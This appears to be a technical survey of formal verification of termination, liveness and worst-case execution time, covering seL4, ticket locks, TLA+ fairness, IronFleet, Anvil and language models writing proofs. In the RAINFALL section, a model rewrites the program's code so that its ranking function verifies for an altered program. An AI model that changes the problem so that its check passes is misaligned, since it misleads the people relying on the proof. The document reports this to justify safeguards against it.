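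The parser of CompCert, a verified C compiler, once got its fuel, the limit on its number of steps, from the OCaml definition `let rec fuel = S fuel`. This defines a number as one more than itself, so the fuel never runs out. Every natural number in Rocq's logic is finite, so the proof did not cover the value the program used. In 2019 the developers replaced it with fuel given as a logarithm. The example value for Menhir, the tool that generates the parser, is 50, which allows 2^50 steps, or 13 days at a billion steps a second. The parser's author had earlier listed termination on all inputs among the things still to prove, in Gallium's *Verifying a parser for a C compiler (continued)*.

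### Termination in seL4

Klein and colleagues proved in 2009 that every call to the seL4 kernel terminates and returns to user level, so no program can make the kernel loop for ever. This closes the simplest form of the availability gap. Termination matters more in a kernel than in other software. seL4 runs with interrupts mostly disabled, so an endless loop inside it would stop every program on the processor.

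Most kernel operations are short, but the cleanup needed to destroy an object has no fixed limit. The designers therefore placed a few points in the code where the kernel checks for a waiting interrupt. If it finds one, the kernel records its progress, returns to the boundary with user programs, handles the interrupt, and then restarts the operation from the recorded point. If another thread tries to destroy the same object in the meantime, it continues the work instead of waiting for the first thread.

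The termination theorem puts no number on how long a call takes.

### Language models

Sultan and colleagues tested language models on the termination category of SV-COMP 2025, an annual competition for verification tools. The category has 2,328 C programs, about two thirds of which terminate on all inputs. For each program, the model answered "terminates", "does not terminate" or "unknown". A correct "terminates" scored 2 points and a wrong one scored −32. A correct "does not terminate" scored 1 point, but only if the model also supplied a valid description of an endless run, called a witness. A wrong "does not terminate" scored −16.

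The language models scored highest when they gave ten answers per program and any disagreement counted as "unknown". GPT-5 then scored 3,520 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 3,448, out of a possible 4,079. With a single answer per program, they scored 3,211 and 2,737. The winning tool, PROTON, scored 3,685, and the runner-up, UAutomizer, scored 3,334.

These are 2025 models, and newer ones have overtaken them. A more lasting limitation is that the competition did not ask the models to prove their "terminates" answers. The models did much worse when they had to provide evidence. Only 41 per cent of GPT-5's correct "does not terminate" answers came with a witness that the checker accepted, though this figure may be somewhat low because Sultan and colleagues used one checker where the competition uses several. Scores also fell as programs got longer, and GPT-5 failed on 15 per cent of one group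 of multi-threaded programs, where threads can wait for each other.

A ranking function can add to a correctness theorem because a verifier can check it no matter who wrote it, whereas an unproved verdict that a program terminates adds nothing. Li and colleagues built RAINFALL on this principle. It inserts four gaps into a C program with a single loop, and a language model fills them with a candidate ranking function and the assertions it must satisfy. Software then checks that the model left the original program unchanged, that the assertions are complete and that they hold. If a check fails, the model gets the error, often with a counterexample, and tries again, for a total of up to six attempts.

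The first check is necessary. In one example, the model changed x = x − y to x = x − 1 and then gave a valid ranking function for the altered program instead of the original.

With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, RAINFALL proved termination for 333 of 358 programs (93 per cent), 302 of them on the first attempt. PROTON proved 311 and UAutomizer 283. RAINFALL and PROTON together proved 346. In five of the nine failures in one test set, the verifier couldn't check the model's proposed candidates within 60 seconds, and three of those five passed when it had ten minutes. All the programs were known to terminate, some appeared in both test sets, and the models may have seen them in training, so success on unfamiliar code could be lower.

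Larger proofs are also possible. In *LLM-Assisted Verification in Dafny*, Wesselink, Huizing and van de Wetering (2026) used Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 to verify 37 algorithms, mostly on graphs, under human supervision. The models wrote the termination measures and the invariants. A person approved each specification before the proof began, and tools checked that the models had not changed it or added unproved assumptions.

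### A loop that takes 585 years

A loop that starts i at 0 and adds 1 while i < 2^64 has the ranking function 2^64 − i, which Dafny would infer automatically. At a billion steps a second, the loop takes about 585 years. The slow version of the lookup service could contain this loop and still have a proof of total correctness.

A ranking function whose value is a single whole number limits the number of passes through the loop. For Euclid's algorithm, the sum of the two numbers starts at m + n and never goes below 2, so there are at most m + n − 2 passes. A caller can rely on this limit only if the theorem includes it, and an ordinary termination theorem does not.

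A termination proof that uses a pair in lexicographic order may give no useful limit on the number of steps, because each time the first number falls, the second can jump to any value. Dafny's tutorial proves termination this way for the Ackermann function, which has three rules: Ack(0, n) = n + 1, Ack(m, 0) = Ack(m − 1, 1), and otherwise Ack(m, n) = Ack(m − 1, Ack(m, n − 1)). The proof is one line, with the pair (m, n) as its measure. Yet Ack(4, 2) has 19,729 digits, and because the rules build the result by adding 1 at a time, computing it directly takes more calls than there are atoms in the observable universe.

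## Proving that concurrent and distributed systems make progress

A ranking function shows that a program stops if nothing interferes with it. A real lookup service usually runs several threads, so that one slow request doesn't hold up the others, and often runs on several machines, so that it keeps working if one fails. Threads and machines wait for each other, so a proof that one finishes its work must also cover what the others do.

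### Three ways for two threads to get stuck

Suppose threads A and B both update the table of phone numbers, and only one may do so at a time. They share a lock made of two flags, one for each thread. To update the table, a thread raises its own flag and then reads the other thread's. If the other flag is down, the thread updates the table and then lowers its own flag. The two threads can never update the table at the same time, because whichever raised its flag later would have found the other flag up.

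The designer still has to decide what a thread does when it finds the other thread's flag up. If it keeps its own flag up and waits, two threads that raise their flags at the same moment will wait for each other forever, which is called deadlock.

Suppose instead that the thread lowers its flag and tries again. If A and B move in step, both raise their flags, check each other's, lower their own, and repeat the cycle forever. This is livelock, in which both threads keep running but neither gets any work done.

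The same design can also fail when the threads are out of step. While A is inside, B raises its flag, sees that A's is up and lowers its own again. A then leaves and comes back while B's flag is down. If this happens every time, A keeps updating the table and B never does. This is starvation, in which the system as a whole makes progress but one thread doesn't.

In all three cases the safety theorem "A and B are never both inside" holds.

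### Why a spin lock can starve a thread and a ticket lock cannot

Most processors have an instruction that marks a lock as taken and returns whether it was free before, in one indivisible step. To use a spin lock, a thread only has to repeat this instruction until it finds the lock free, then mark it free again when it is done. Whenever the lock is free, the next thread to try gets it, so A and B can't block each other the way they do with flags.

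B can still starve. A takes the lock, B tries and fails, A releases the lock, and A takes it again before B's next try. This can repeat forever. The scheduler is fair in this run, since B gets a turn in every round, but those turns always come while A holds the lock.

A ticket lock works like the numbered tickets at a shop counter. It stores two numbers, the next ticket to hand out and the ticket now being served. A thread takes a ticket, which raises the first number by 1, and waits until its ticket is being served. When it releases the lock, it raises the second number by 1. Threads that arrive later get higher tickets, so they can't overtake a thread that is already waiting.

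*CertiKOS* (Gu, Shao and colleagues, 2016) describes an operating-system kernel with locks of this kind. Its developers proved that the waiting loop ends if the scheduler gives every processor a turn within some number of steps s and every thread that gets the lock releases it within some number of steps m. With c processors, the loop ends after at most s × m × c passes. The release condition resembles the user agreement in Yu and Gligor's resource allocator, since a thread that keeps the lock makes the other threads wait.

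The scheduler can itself be proved to meet the scheduling condition. *Fair Operational Semantics* (2023) includes machine-checked proofs that a simple scheduler and a ticket lock are both fair.

The CertiKOS developers originally had each thread wait while the number being served was less than its ticket. This version passed all their tests, but while trying to prove it correct, they noticed that the ticket counter wraps round to 0 after 2^32 tickets. The number being served can't be less than 0, so the thread with ticket 0 would enter at once, even if another thread held the lock. Making each thread wait until the number being served equals its ticket avoids the problem.

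### Always, eventually and leads to

To prove statements like "B eventually gets the lock" about larger systems, verifiers use temporal logic, which extends ordinary logic with operators about the future. Lamport's version, the temporal logic of actions (TLA), has three that matter here:

- □P, "always P", means that P holds now and in every later state.
- ◇P, "eventually P", means that P holds now or in some later state.
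- P ⇝ Q, "P leads to Q", means that whenever P holds, Q holds then or later. It is short for □(P ⇒ ◇Q).

Combining the operators gives □◇P, which means that P holds infinitely often, and ◇□P, which means that P holds permanently from some point on. For the lookup service, guaranteed service is expressed as "request r has arrived" ⇝ "request r has an answer", for every r.

TLA+ is a specification language built on this logic, and engineers at Amazon, MongoDB and elsewhere use it to describe distributed systems. *TLA-Verus* (Strelbytska, Mészáros et al., 2026) gives the standard form of a TLA+ specification as Init ∧ □[Next] ∧ F. Init describes the possible starting states. □[Next] requires every step either to be one the system can take or to change nothing. These two parts allow a run in which nothing ever happens, so they can't imply any progress without F, the fairness assumptions.

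An action is a kind of step, such as "B takes the lock", and it is enabled in a state if it could happen next. Weak fairness for an action means that if the action stays enabled, it eventually happens. Strong fairness means that it eventually happens if it keeps becoming enabled, even if it is disabled in between.

In the run where the spin lock starves B, the action "B takes the lock" is enabled each time A releases the lock and disabled each time A takes it back. Weak fairness allows this run because the action never stays enabled, but strong fairness excludes it. The spin lock doesn't record who has been waiting, so nothing in the program guarantees strong fairness. The ticket lock needs only weak fairness, because once B's number comes up, it stays up until B has had its turn.

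### Lamport's WF1 rule

WF1 is the basic rule for proving that P leads to Q under weak fairness. Sun, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Anvil*, state it with four premises about some action A:

- Any step from a state where P holds leads to a state where P or Q holds.
- If A happens in a state where P holds, Q holds in the next state.
- A is enabled whenever P holds.
- A is weakly fair.

To see why this is enough, suppose that P holds but Q never becomes true. P can stop holding only when Q becomes true, so P holds forever. A is therefore enabled forever, and by weak fairness it eventually happens. This makes Q true, which contradicts the assumption.

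To prove this for the ticket lock, let P be "B is waiting with ticket 7 and the number being served is 7", let Q be "B holds the lock", and let A be B's next read of that number.

Other threads may take tickets or look at the number being served, but neither action changes it. Only a thread that holds the lock can change it, by releasing the lock, and the holder always has the ticket being served. That ticket is 7, which only B has, and B doesn't hold the lock yet. So P lasts until B looks. When B looks, the numbers match and B gets the lock. A waiting thread can always look, and the scheduler is fair to B by assumption. All four premises hold, so P ⇝ Q.

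Suppose B has ticket 7 while the number being served is 5. By the same argument, the thread with ticket 5 eventually gets the lock. Since we assume that every holder releases the lock, the number then becomes 6, and after one more round it becomes 7. Leads-to statements can be chained this way because if P ⇝ Q and Q ⇝ R, then P ⇝ R. Sun and colleagues used that fact more than 50 times in their proofs.

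The number of tickets ahead of B, here 7 − 5 = 2, drops by 1 with each release and never goes up. It is a ranking function for the whole system, and other threads perform most of the releases that lower it.

### Why safety is easier to prove

The proof above relied on the invariant that whoever holds the lock has the ticket being served. To prove an invariant, a verifier checks that it holds at the start and that each possible step preserves it. The verifier needs to look at only two neighbouring states at a time. It also needs no assumption about scheduling, because a thread that never runs can't break an invariant.

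Proving progress also requires invariants, along with a fairness assumption for each action in the chain and a measure that decreases. It involves reasoning about infinite runs, which automatic provers handle badly. Sun and colleagues point out that solvers such as Z3, which Dafny and Verus use, have no decision procedure for temporal operators.

In the IronFleet project, discussed below, proving liveness increased the amount of proof from 5.4 to 7.7 lines for each line of executable code.

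### Turning liveness into safety

Since safety is easier to prove, some methods turn a liveness question into a safety question. For a system with finitely many states, they look for a loop, because if such a system can run forever without doing the required thing, it can do so by returning to an earlier state and repeating the same steps.

In the flag lock, both threads start with their flags down. If each thread raises its flag, checks the other's and lowers its own, the system can return to its starting state after six steps. Both threads have had turns but neither has entered the critical section, so repeating this loop is a livelock. To search for such loops, a tool adds a second copy of the state to the system. It saves the current state there at an arbitrary moment, then checks whether the system ever returns to that state with every fairness assumption met along the way and without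 the required event occurring. The absence of any such return is a safety property, and proving it establishes liveness.

This method fails on the ticket lock, whose counters are treated as unlimited numbers and grow forever. No state ever repeats, so the absence of a loop doesn't prove that the lock makes progress. In 2018, Padon and colleagues published an extension of the method for such systems, which is included in Ivy, a verification tool for distributed protocols. It compares states only on a finite set of objects, which it collects during the run. A finite set has only finitely many possible descriptions, so an endless run must eventually repeat one. If a proof shows that no description can repeat without the required event happening in between, the system makes progress.

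When two different states share a description, the method reports a loop that doesn't exist, and the user has to add information that tells the states apart. Strelbytska and colleagues say the drawback is that users must encode fairness, and predictions about the rest of the run, by hand. Sun and colleagues say that Ivy automates more of the proof than their own method but restricts the logic people can use to describe the system.

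Reinhard (2024), in *Semi-Automated Modular Formal Verification of Critical Software*, develops another approach, for threads that wait by looping until something changes. The person writing the proof attaches an imaginary signal to each waiting loop and requires some thread to set it. The signals have a fixed order, and a thread may wait for a signal only if every signal it must still set ranks higher. This rules out circular waiting. If thread A waits for signal 1 and must still set signal 2, then signal 2 ranks above signal 1, so thread B cannot wait for signal 2 while it must still set signal 1. Each thread's proof can then be checked separately, although the result still depends on a fair scheduler.

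### What the Fischer–Lynch–Paterson result excludes

Now suppose the lookup service keeps copies of its table on three machines. The machines have to agree on the order of updates, or their tables will differ. This is the consensus problem, and there is an unavoidable limit on proving that a solution to it makes progress.

Fischer, Lynch and Paterson proved in 1985 that no deterministic algorithm can guarantee that the machines always reach a decision if messages may take arbitrarily long and even one machine may crash. The other machines can't tell whether a silent machine has crashed or is just slow. To survive a crash, the algorithm has to be able to continue without any particular machine, so it may move on just before a message it needed to reach a decision arrives.

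The proof shows that every such algorithm has a starting state from which either outcome is still possible. From any undecided state, and for any message in transit, some order of events delivers that message and still leaves the outcome open. Repeating this forever gives a run in which every message arrives, no machine crashes and no machine ever decides.

Under this result, an algorithm can still guarantee that the machines never disagree, and it can still reach a decision in nearly all runs. The result doesn't cover algorithms that make random choices, which can reach a decision with probability 1, or networks with a limit on delay.

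In 1988, Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer described a compromise called partial synchrony. Messages may be delayed for any length of time up to some unknown moment, but after that every message arrives within a fixed time. Consensus algorithms such as the usual form of Paxos have one machine act as leader. The others replace the leader if they hear nothing for a while, and they can wait longer after each replacement. These algorithms are safe regardless of timing. They make progress once messages arrive within the fixed time and the waits are longer than the actual delay, because the machines then no longer replace a working leader by mistake and it can finish its work.

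### Four projects with liveness proofs

Strelbytska and colleagues credit IronFleet, a 2015 Microsoft project written in Dafny, with pioneering proofs of temporal properties in a general-purpose program verifier. Its developers built IronRSL, which uses Paxos to run copies of a program on several machines, and IronKV, a distributed key-value store. They proved that if a client keeps sending a request to all the copies in IronRSL, it eventually gets a reply. The proof is a long chain of WF1 steps. A copy that receives a request and sees no progress eventually suspects the current leader and notifies the next candidate, which takes over once it is notified by enough copies.

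To make these steps easier, the developers used only actions that are always enabled. For example, they would write "pass on the lock if you hold it, and otherwise do nothing" instead of "pass on the lock", which is impossible without the lock. WF1's condition about enabled actions then holds automatically, and a loop that runs through all the actions in turn makes them fair.

The theorem for IronRSL assumes that a majority of the machines keep running their main loops at some minimum rate, that they never run out of memory, and that messages among them eventually arrive on time. The theorem for IronKV is that its transmission component delivers every message if the network eventually delivers any message that a machine keeps sending. Researchers later found bugs in the code around IronFleet's proofs.

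CertiKOS, developed at Yale, is a method for building verified kernels in layers. Yale's *Advanced Development of Certified OS Kernels* (2015) lists availability properties, "to counter denial-of-service attacks", among the things such a kernel should let people prove. The main kernel built with CertiKOS, mC2, has 6,500 lines of C and assembly and runs on several processors at once. seL4's proof of termination could treat the kernel as a single program with interrupts mostly off, but in mC2 a call on one processor may have to wait for a lock held on another. The developers therefore needed the ticket-lock argument to prove that every system call eventually returns. They also found a fault in a shared queue design from a popular operating-systems textbook that could leave a thread asleep with nothing to wake it. The concurrency work took less than two person-years.

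Anvil is a framework for verifying Kubernetes controllers. Kubernetes runs programs on clusters of machines, and a controller is a loop that compares the cluster with a description of what its users want and corrects any difference. Sun and colleagues illustrate the typical bug with a controller that sets up ZooKeeper, a coordination service. It creates a network service, then a configuration, then the servers. If the controller crashes after creating the service, it restarts, sees that the service exists and skips creating both the service and the configuration. The cluster then never reaches the desired state, although each step looked reasonable.

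They proved □desire(d) ⇝ □match(d) for every description d, which means that if users settle on d for good, the cluster eventually matches d and stays that way. Of the bugs that two recent testing tools had found in popular controllers, 70 (69 per cent) would violate this property. The team verified controllers for ZooKeeper, RabbitMQ and FluentBit, which took about two and a half person-months each. One bug they caught was a livelock. A naming rule copied from the official RabbitMQ controller gave the network services of two different clusters the same name, so the controller would have kept switching one object back and forth between two descriptions.

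The theorem covers any number of crashes and failed requests, provided they eventually stop. It also assumes that Kubernetes' built-in controllers eventually stop competing to update the same objects. Later tests injected hundreds of crashes and found no fault in recovery, but other tests found one bug in the verified ZooKeeper controller. The controller got stuck when a bad configuration left ZooKeeper running but unable to accept changes, a case missing from the team's trusted description of ZooKeeper.

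Strelbytska and colleagues tried to write such proofs in bulk with AI agents. They collected 16,459 pairs, each containing a TLA+ specification and a property, from public code repositories and translated them into Verus, the Rust verifier, using Anvil's definitions of the temporal operators. One agent, running Anthropic's Claude Opus, wrote each proof. A second agent reviewed it, and scripts rejected proofs that changed the problem or assumed the answer.

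A conventional translation program produced 5,160 usable tasks, and the agents proved 3,094 of them, or 60 per cent. A language model translated a second set, and the agents proved 492 of 500 tasks sampled from it. However, the sample included only problems they had already proved in the conventional translation, so the result doesn't measure success on new problems.

| Mechanically translated tasks | Usable | Proved | Share |
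|---|---|---|---|
| Liveness | 809 | 304 | 38% |
| All other kinds | 4,351 | 2,790 | 64% |

Some of the unproved tasks are probably false as stated, since a specification that leaves out a fairness assumption may allow the system to make no progress. Strelbytska and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't reliably tell false statements from true ones that are hard to prove.

A separate test avoids this problem by using only tasks known to be provable. Eleven models each had three attempts at each of 40 tasks, ten of them about liveness. Together they solved 58 of 110 liveness tasks in the mechanical translation and 62 of 110 in the other, compared with 73 to 78 of 110 for each of the other kinds of task. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-sol-pro solved every task, but slightly weaker models did much worse. GPT-5.6-terra, for example, solved all ten invariant tasks but only four of ten liveness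 tasks in the mechanical translation. Proving liveness for specifications of this size is therefore no longer the bottleneck for the best models.

The specification can still be wrong. In one case, an agent had to prove that an election protocol never has two leaders in the same term. It first claimed that this was false and gave a ten-step counterexample. A reviewing agent found that the first step was impossible, because the specification required the set of messages to equal two different sets at once. With two or more machines, no machine could become a candidate. The first agent then proved the safety property, which was true only because the protocol couldn't elect anyone. The specification also included a liveness property, that some machine eventually becomes leader, which every run with three or more machines violates. Trying to prove progress can expose a specification under which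 the protocol does nothing, a problem that a safety proof may not reveal.

All of these proofs concern specifications. The team left it to later work to connect them to running code.

### Which premises can an attacker break?

Each of these theorems has the form "if the premises hold, the system makes progress". If an attacker breaks a premise, the theorem is still true, but it no longer guarantees anything about the system.

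| System | Guarantee | How someone could break a premise |
|---|---|---|
| Ticket lock | Every waiting thread gets the lock | Keep the lock, or keep the waiting thread from running |
| IronRSL | A client that keeps asking gets a reply | Delay messages between copies, or overload the machines |
| IronKV | Every message arrives in the end | Drop all packets between two machines |
| Anvil's controllers | The cluster reaches the desired state | Keep changing the description, or keep crashing the controller |
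| mC2 | Every system call returns | Only by interfering with the processors themselves |

**Message delivery.** An attacker who controls a router between two IronKV machines can drop every packet. The sender keeps resending, as its code requires, but nothing reaches the other machine. IronFleet's proofs also assume that nobody alters packets or forges their sender addresses. This assumption is reasonable inside a data centre, but on the open internet it would need cryptography, without which the safety theorems would not apply either.

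**A timely network.** An attacker can stop IronRSL from making progress without blocking all of its traffic, by delaying the current leader's messages until the other copies give up on it and then doing the same to each new leader. If the copies wait longer each time, the attacker has to delay messages for longer too. The copies never disagree, but no client gets an answer. This is close to the run that Fischer, Lynch and Paterson constructed, except that a person chooses the delays.

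**Fair scheduling.** Many real-time systems always run the thread with the highest priority. An attacker who can run a program at high priority can use an endless loop to keep every lower-priority thread on that processor from running. The ticket lock still hands out the right numbers, but the thread with ticket 7 waits forever.

IronRSL's liveness proof assumes that its machines keep up a minimum rate and never run out of memory. Anyone who can send valid requests faster than the machines process them could break both assumptions, without tampering with the network or guessing a password.

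Anvil's premise that users settle on a description is even easier to break. A user with permission to edit the description can change it every few seconds. Sun and colleagues give this example and note that such a run satisfies the property vacuously. A controller outside their model could also conflict with the verified one over the same object forever, and they say that Anvil can't rule this out.

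mC2 holds up better because fewer of its premises are about outsiders. Its lock theorem requires every holder to release the lock, but only kernel code ever holds these locks, and the developers proved that this code releases them. A hostile program running on top of the kernel can't break that premise. What remains is an assumption that the hardware gives every processor its turn.

The premises about the network and about crashes have the form "eventually always". A finite attack cannot make them false, because they only require the disruption to stop eventually. Once it stops, the theorem guarantees that the system recovers without help. An attacker could permanently stop the buggy ZooKeeper controller's set-up by causing a single crash at the right moment. With a verified controller, the attacker would have to keep causing crashes to prolong the outage.

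But the theorems for IronRSL and Anvil's controllers are liveness theorems, so they set no limit on how long recovery may take once the attack stops.

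## Worst-case execution time analysis

To guarantee a response within 100 milliseconds, engineers must know how long the code can take. The worst-case execution time (WCET) is the longest time a piece of code can take on given hardware, over all inputs and starting states. Engineers can rarely find it exactly, so they compute a safe upper bound, which the WCET cannot exceed. A bound far above the WCET is still safe, but a designer who relies on it has to buy a faster processor and leave most of its capacity unused.

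### Why measurement gives no safe bound

The simplest way to estimate worst-case execution time is to run the code many times, take the longest time and add a margin. But thirty independent yes-or-no branches in a row give more than a billion paths, too many to test them all.

The same path through a program can take different times on the same input, because modern processors keep hidden state. The most important part of this state is the cache, a small, fast memory that holds recently used data. Loading data from the cache is often 10 to 100 times as fast as loading it from main memory. Blackham (2013), in *Towards Verified Microkernels for Real-Time Mixed-Criticality Systems*, explains that the number of hidden states grows exponentially as designers add features like caches, so random tests are very unlikely to reach the worst one. Even engineers who know which state is worst may be unable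 to force the hardware into it. Blackham gives the example of RTLinux, a real-time version of Linux. Its developers published bounds based on measurements in 1997, and other researchers showed in 2001 that those bounds were wrong.

A measured maximum is weakest against an attacker, who can search for the slow cases that the testers missed.

The alternative is static analysis, which computes a bound from the code and a model of the processor without running the code. An error in the model can make the bound unsafe. Blackham mentions an engineer who found discrepancies in the instruction timings published by one prominent processor maker. Some researchers therefore prefer hybrid methods, which time pieces of code on the real chip and combine the results by analysis, but the bounds are only probable. For deadlines that a system must never miss, engineers generally use static analysis and take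 measurements to check the model.

### From the compiled program to its longest path

*WCET*, a page by Trustworthy Systems, the Sydney research group behind seL4, describes the usual steps. The analysis starts from the compiled program because a compiler can rearrange or remove much of the source code.

A tool extracts the control-flow graph from this binary. The graph's nodes are basic blocks, runs of instructions that the processor always executes from first to last, and its edges are the possible jumps between them. Some jumps are hard to follow because the program computes their target while it runs, for example through a function pointer. seL4 never stores function pointers at run time, which made its graph much easier to build.

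The analysis then needs a limit on how many times each loop can run, since otherwise the longest path has no end. A ranking function can provide this limit, but ranking functions are hard to find in a binary. The tool often can't determine whether two pointers point to the same memory, so it must assume that any write might change the loop's counter.

Many paths through the graph can never run, because they require contradictory conditions. In seL4, for instance, one function often checks an object's type and then calls another function that checks the type again. In the graph, the second function can take its slowest branch for any type, although the type can't have changed in between. Analysts add constraints that exclude these infeasible paths.

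The analysis also needs an upper bound on the number of cycles each basic block takes, which it derives from a model of the processor. The usual technique is abstract interpretation, which tracks a description covering every possible state of the cache and the pipeline (the part of the processor that works on several instructions at once) at each point in the program. Where two paths meet, the analysis merges their descriptions. If data is in the cache on one path but not on the other, the analysis can no longer assume a hit. Merging loses information, so the bound rises, but it never falls below the true worst case.

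The precision of the cache model greatly affects the execution time bound. Suppose a loop reads the same address 100 times, and a hit takes 1 cycle and a miss takes 100. The bound for the reads is 199 cycles if the analysis can show that only the first read misses, but 10,000 if it has to assume that every read does.

Finally, the tool turns the search for the longest path into an integer linear program, so it doesn't have to list the paths one by one. The program maximises a sum subject to linear constraints on whole numbers. The unknowns are how many times each block runs, and the constraints require that the analysed code enters each block as often as it leaves it.

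Take a function with a single loop. Entering and leaving the function cost 10 cycles each, and the loop test costs 5. Each pass through the loop takes either branch A, which costs 20 cycles, or branch B, which costs 50. The loop makes at most 100 passes. If the test runs t times, A runs a times and B runs b times, the solver has to maximise

20 + 5t + 20a + 50b

subject to a + b ≤ 100 and t = a + b + 1, because the test runs once before every pass and once more when the loop ends. The maximum is at a = 0, b = 100 and t = 101, which gives 20 + 505 + 5,000 = 5,525 cycles.

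Now suppose branch B sets a flag that forces the next pass to take branch A. B can then run on at most every second pass, so b ≤ 50. The maximum is now at a = b = 50, and the bound falls to 20 + 505 + 1,000 + 2,500 = 4,025 cycles.

An analyst who overlooks the flag gets 5,525, which is too high but safe. But an analyst who sets the loop limit too low, or excludes a path that can run, gets a bound that the program can exceed. For a long time people supplied both loop limits and path exclusions by hand, so the safety of the bound depended on their not making such mistakes.

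### Where the processor model can fail

When the cache analysis can't tell whether a load hits or misses, assuming a miss is unsafe on some processors. A miss takes longer, but a delay in one instruction can make the whole program finish sooner. Engineers call this a timing anomaly.

It can happen on an out-of-order processor, which starts each instruction as soon as its inputs and the hardware unit it needs are ready. Suppose instruction A is a load that takes 2 cycles on a cache hit and 10 on a miss. B needs A's result and occupies the division unit for 10 cycles. C also needs the division unit, for 2 cycles, and is ready at cycle 3. D needs C's result and then takes 20 cycles in another unit.

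If A hits, B takes the division unit at cycle 2. C waits until cycle 12 and finishes at 14, and D finishes at 34. If A misses, C gets the unit at cycle 3 and finishes at 5, and D finishes at 25. B runs from cycle 10 to 20 without delaying anything. The hit makes the program 9 cycles slower. A safe analysis has to consider both cases, and the cases multiply when many loads are uncertain.

Other cores on the same chip also make the analysis harder, because they usually share the path to main memory and often a cache. Suppose four cores take turns to use the memory and each access takes 100 cycles. A miss that takes 100 cycles when the other cores are idle can take 400 when all three are ahead in the queue. Programs on other cores can also push data out of a shared cache and turn hits into misses. A WCET computed for one core alone is then too low. A hostile program can exploit this by reading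 a lot of memory, without any access to its victim's data.

The analysis also needs the maximum number of cycles each instruction can take, and often only the manufacturer knows it. Trustworthy Systems reports that Arm stopped publishing these figures when it moved to out-of-order processors. Arm later resumed publishing them for its simpler in-order processors, which start instructions in program order.

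### Calls with no time limit in a proved kernel

seL4 shows what such an analysis can add to a correctness proof. Since the kernel runs with interrupts mostly disabled, an urgent signal, say from a sensor, may have to wait until the kernel finishes its current operation or reaches a preemption point, one of the places where it checks for a waiting interrupt. The termination theorem of 2009 sets no limit on that wait.

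In 2011 Blackham, Shi and colleagues published *Timing Analysis of a Protected Operating System Kernel*, the first complete worst-case execution time analysis of a kernel that protects programs from each other. They found operations that ran with interrupts disabled and had no fixed time limit.

The seL4 kernel used an optimisation called lazy scheduling. Threads on seL4 often block only briefly when they send each other messages, so the kernel saved work by leaving blocked threads in the queue of runnable threads. The scheduler removed a thread only if it was still blocked when its turn came. In the worst case, the scheduler had to remove a large number of blocked threads before it could choose one to run, and only the memory available for threads limited their number. If each removal causes one cache miss of 100 cycles, removing 100,000 threads takes 10 million cycles, or 12.5 milliseconds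 on the 800 MHz processor that Blackham and colleagues used. A program allowed to create many threads could delay every other program by that long while the kernel still met its specification.

The operations that create and delete kernel objects had the same defect. These loops all end because memory is finite, so neither finding contradicts the termination theorem.

Blackham and colleagues worked with seL4's developers to change the scheduler's queue so that it held only runnable threads, and to add preemption points to the creation and deletion code. The developers had not yet re-verified the changed kernel when the paper appeared.

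The analysis of this modified kernel was large for its time. Its 2,384 basic blocks became about 400,000 once the tool analysed each function separately for every place that calls it. The resulting integer program had 2.3 million variables and took about four hours to solve. Blackham and colleagues set the iteration limits for all 56 loops by hand. The first result was over 20 milliseconds, but it was for a path that could never run, so they added constraints by hand until the longest remaining path looked possible.

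They computed results for two kinds of system. In an open system, the designer can't prevent arbitrary code from running. In a closed system, the designer controls all the code and can restrict it to eight system calls, mostly for passing messages. The distinction depends on who supplies the code, so the lookup service on a machine of its own could be a closed system even though strangers send it requests, whereas a cloud machine that runs customers' programs is open.

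The worst system call in the open system deleted a pool of up to 1,024 address spaces (the private memory maps of programs) and had a computed bound of 1,634.8 microseconds. Blackham and colleagues built a test to trigger the same path on the real chip and measured a longest time of 305.2 microseconds. For the closed system, the computed bound was 387.4 microseconds and the longest measured time was 46.4. After adding the time to deliver an interrupt, they calculated a guaranteed response within 1.74 milliseconds for open systems and 0.49 for closed ones.

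The true worst case of the open system's call lies between the measured 305.2 microseconds and the computed bound of 1,634.8, but its exact value is unknown. Much of the gap comes from the cache. Because the processor chose at random which data to evict, the analysis could safely model the 32-kilobyte cache only as a much simpler 8-kilobyte one. Some probably also comes from infeasible stretches of path that nobody had excluded. Trustworthy Systems thinks the true figure for a later version of the kernel is much closer to the measured time than to the bound, but has no proof.

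### The 2012 redesign and the cost of proving it again

The following year, in *Improving Interrupt Response Time in a Verifiable Protected Microkernel*, Blackham, Shi and Heiser (2012) shortened the remaining long operations. They built large objects from parts that the kernel can add or remove one at a time, a principle they called incremental consistency. Each step leaves everything in a valid state, so the kernel can stop safely between any two steps.

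Deleting a message channel shows how this works. Any number of threads may be queued on the channel. The kernel now closes the channel first so no more threads can join, then removes one thread at a time and checks for interrupts after each. If it has to stop, it can later continue with the threads left in the queue.

On a 532 MHz processor, these changes reduced the computed bound for the worst system call from 3,851 to 332.4 microseconds. The longest time that tests could produce was 101.9 microseconds. Open and closed systems no longer needed separate treatment, because the worst path was now an ordinary operation that sends one message and receives another.

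That path is slow because of how seL4 finds objects. Looking up one address takes up to 32 steps, each of which may miss the cache, and the operation may need 11 such lookups. Blackham notes that real systems normally need only one or two steps per lookup, and that only a system built by an adversary would come close to the worst case.

The same experiments showed that hardware which speeds up typical runs can raise the computed bound. Turning on the processor's second-level cache reduced the longest measured time for a system call from 101.9 to 80.5 microseconds, but raised the bound from 332.4 to 436.3. The second-level cache made each access to main memory slower, and the analysis could not prove enough cache hits to offset the delay.

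Each change to the kernel also affected its proof. About 80 per cent of the properties in the proof state that some operation preserves the kernel's invariants, so adding a preemption point where an invariant doesn't hold requires a lot of proof work. One design for interruptible object creation broke a rule about how free memory is aligned, and Blackham and colleagues estimated that re-verification would take about nine person-months. Blackham's thesis describes a design that requires less proof work, in which the kernel clears the memory for new objects before it changes anything else.

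Verification limited how fast the seL4 kernel could respond to interrupts. In *To Preempt or Not To Preempt, That is the Question*, Blackham, Tang and Heiser (2012) estimated that if seL4's designers gave up formal proof and relied on ordinary testing, its worst-case interrupt response time would fall from about 200,000 cycles to about 32,000. For QNX Neutrino, a commercial real-time kernel that allows interrupts almost everywhere, they computed a worst case of at least 22,000 cycles.

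### Loop limits proved from the source code

In 2011 and 2012, people still supplied the loop bounds and path exclusions by hand. Automatic tools that worked from the binary alone later found bounds for only 18 of the 32 seL4 loops they were given.

Sewell, Kam and Heiser solved this problem in 2016, in *Complete, High-Assurance Determination of Loop Bounds and Infeasible Paths for WCET Analysis*. They reused the tool that checks, function by function, that the compiler translated seL4's C code correctly. The tool matches the binary to the C program, so facts proved about the C program can also be used to analyse the binary.

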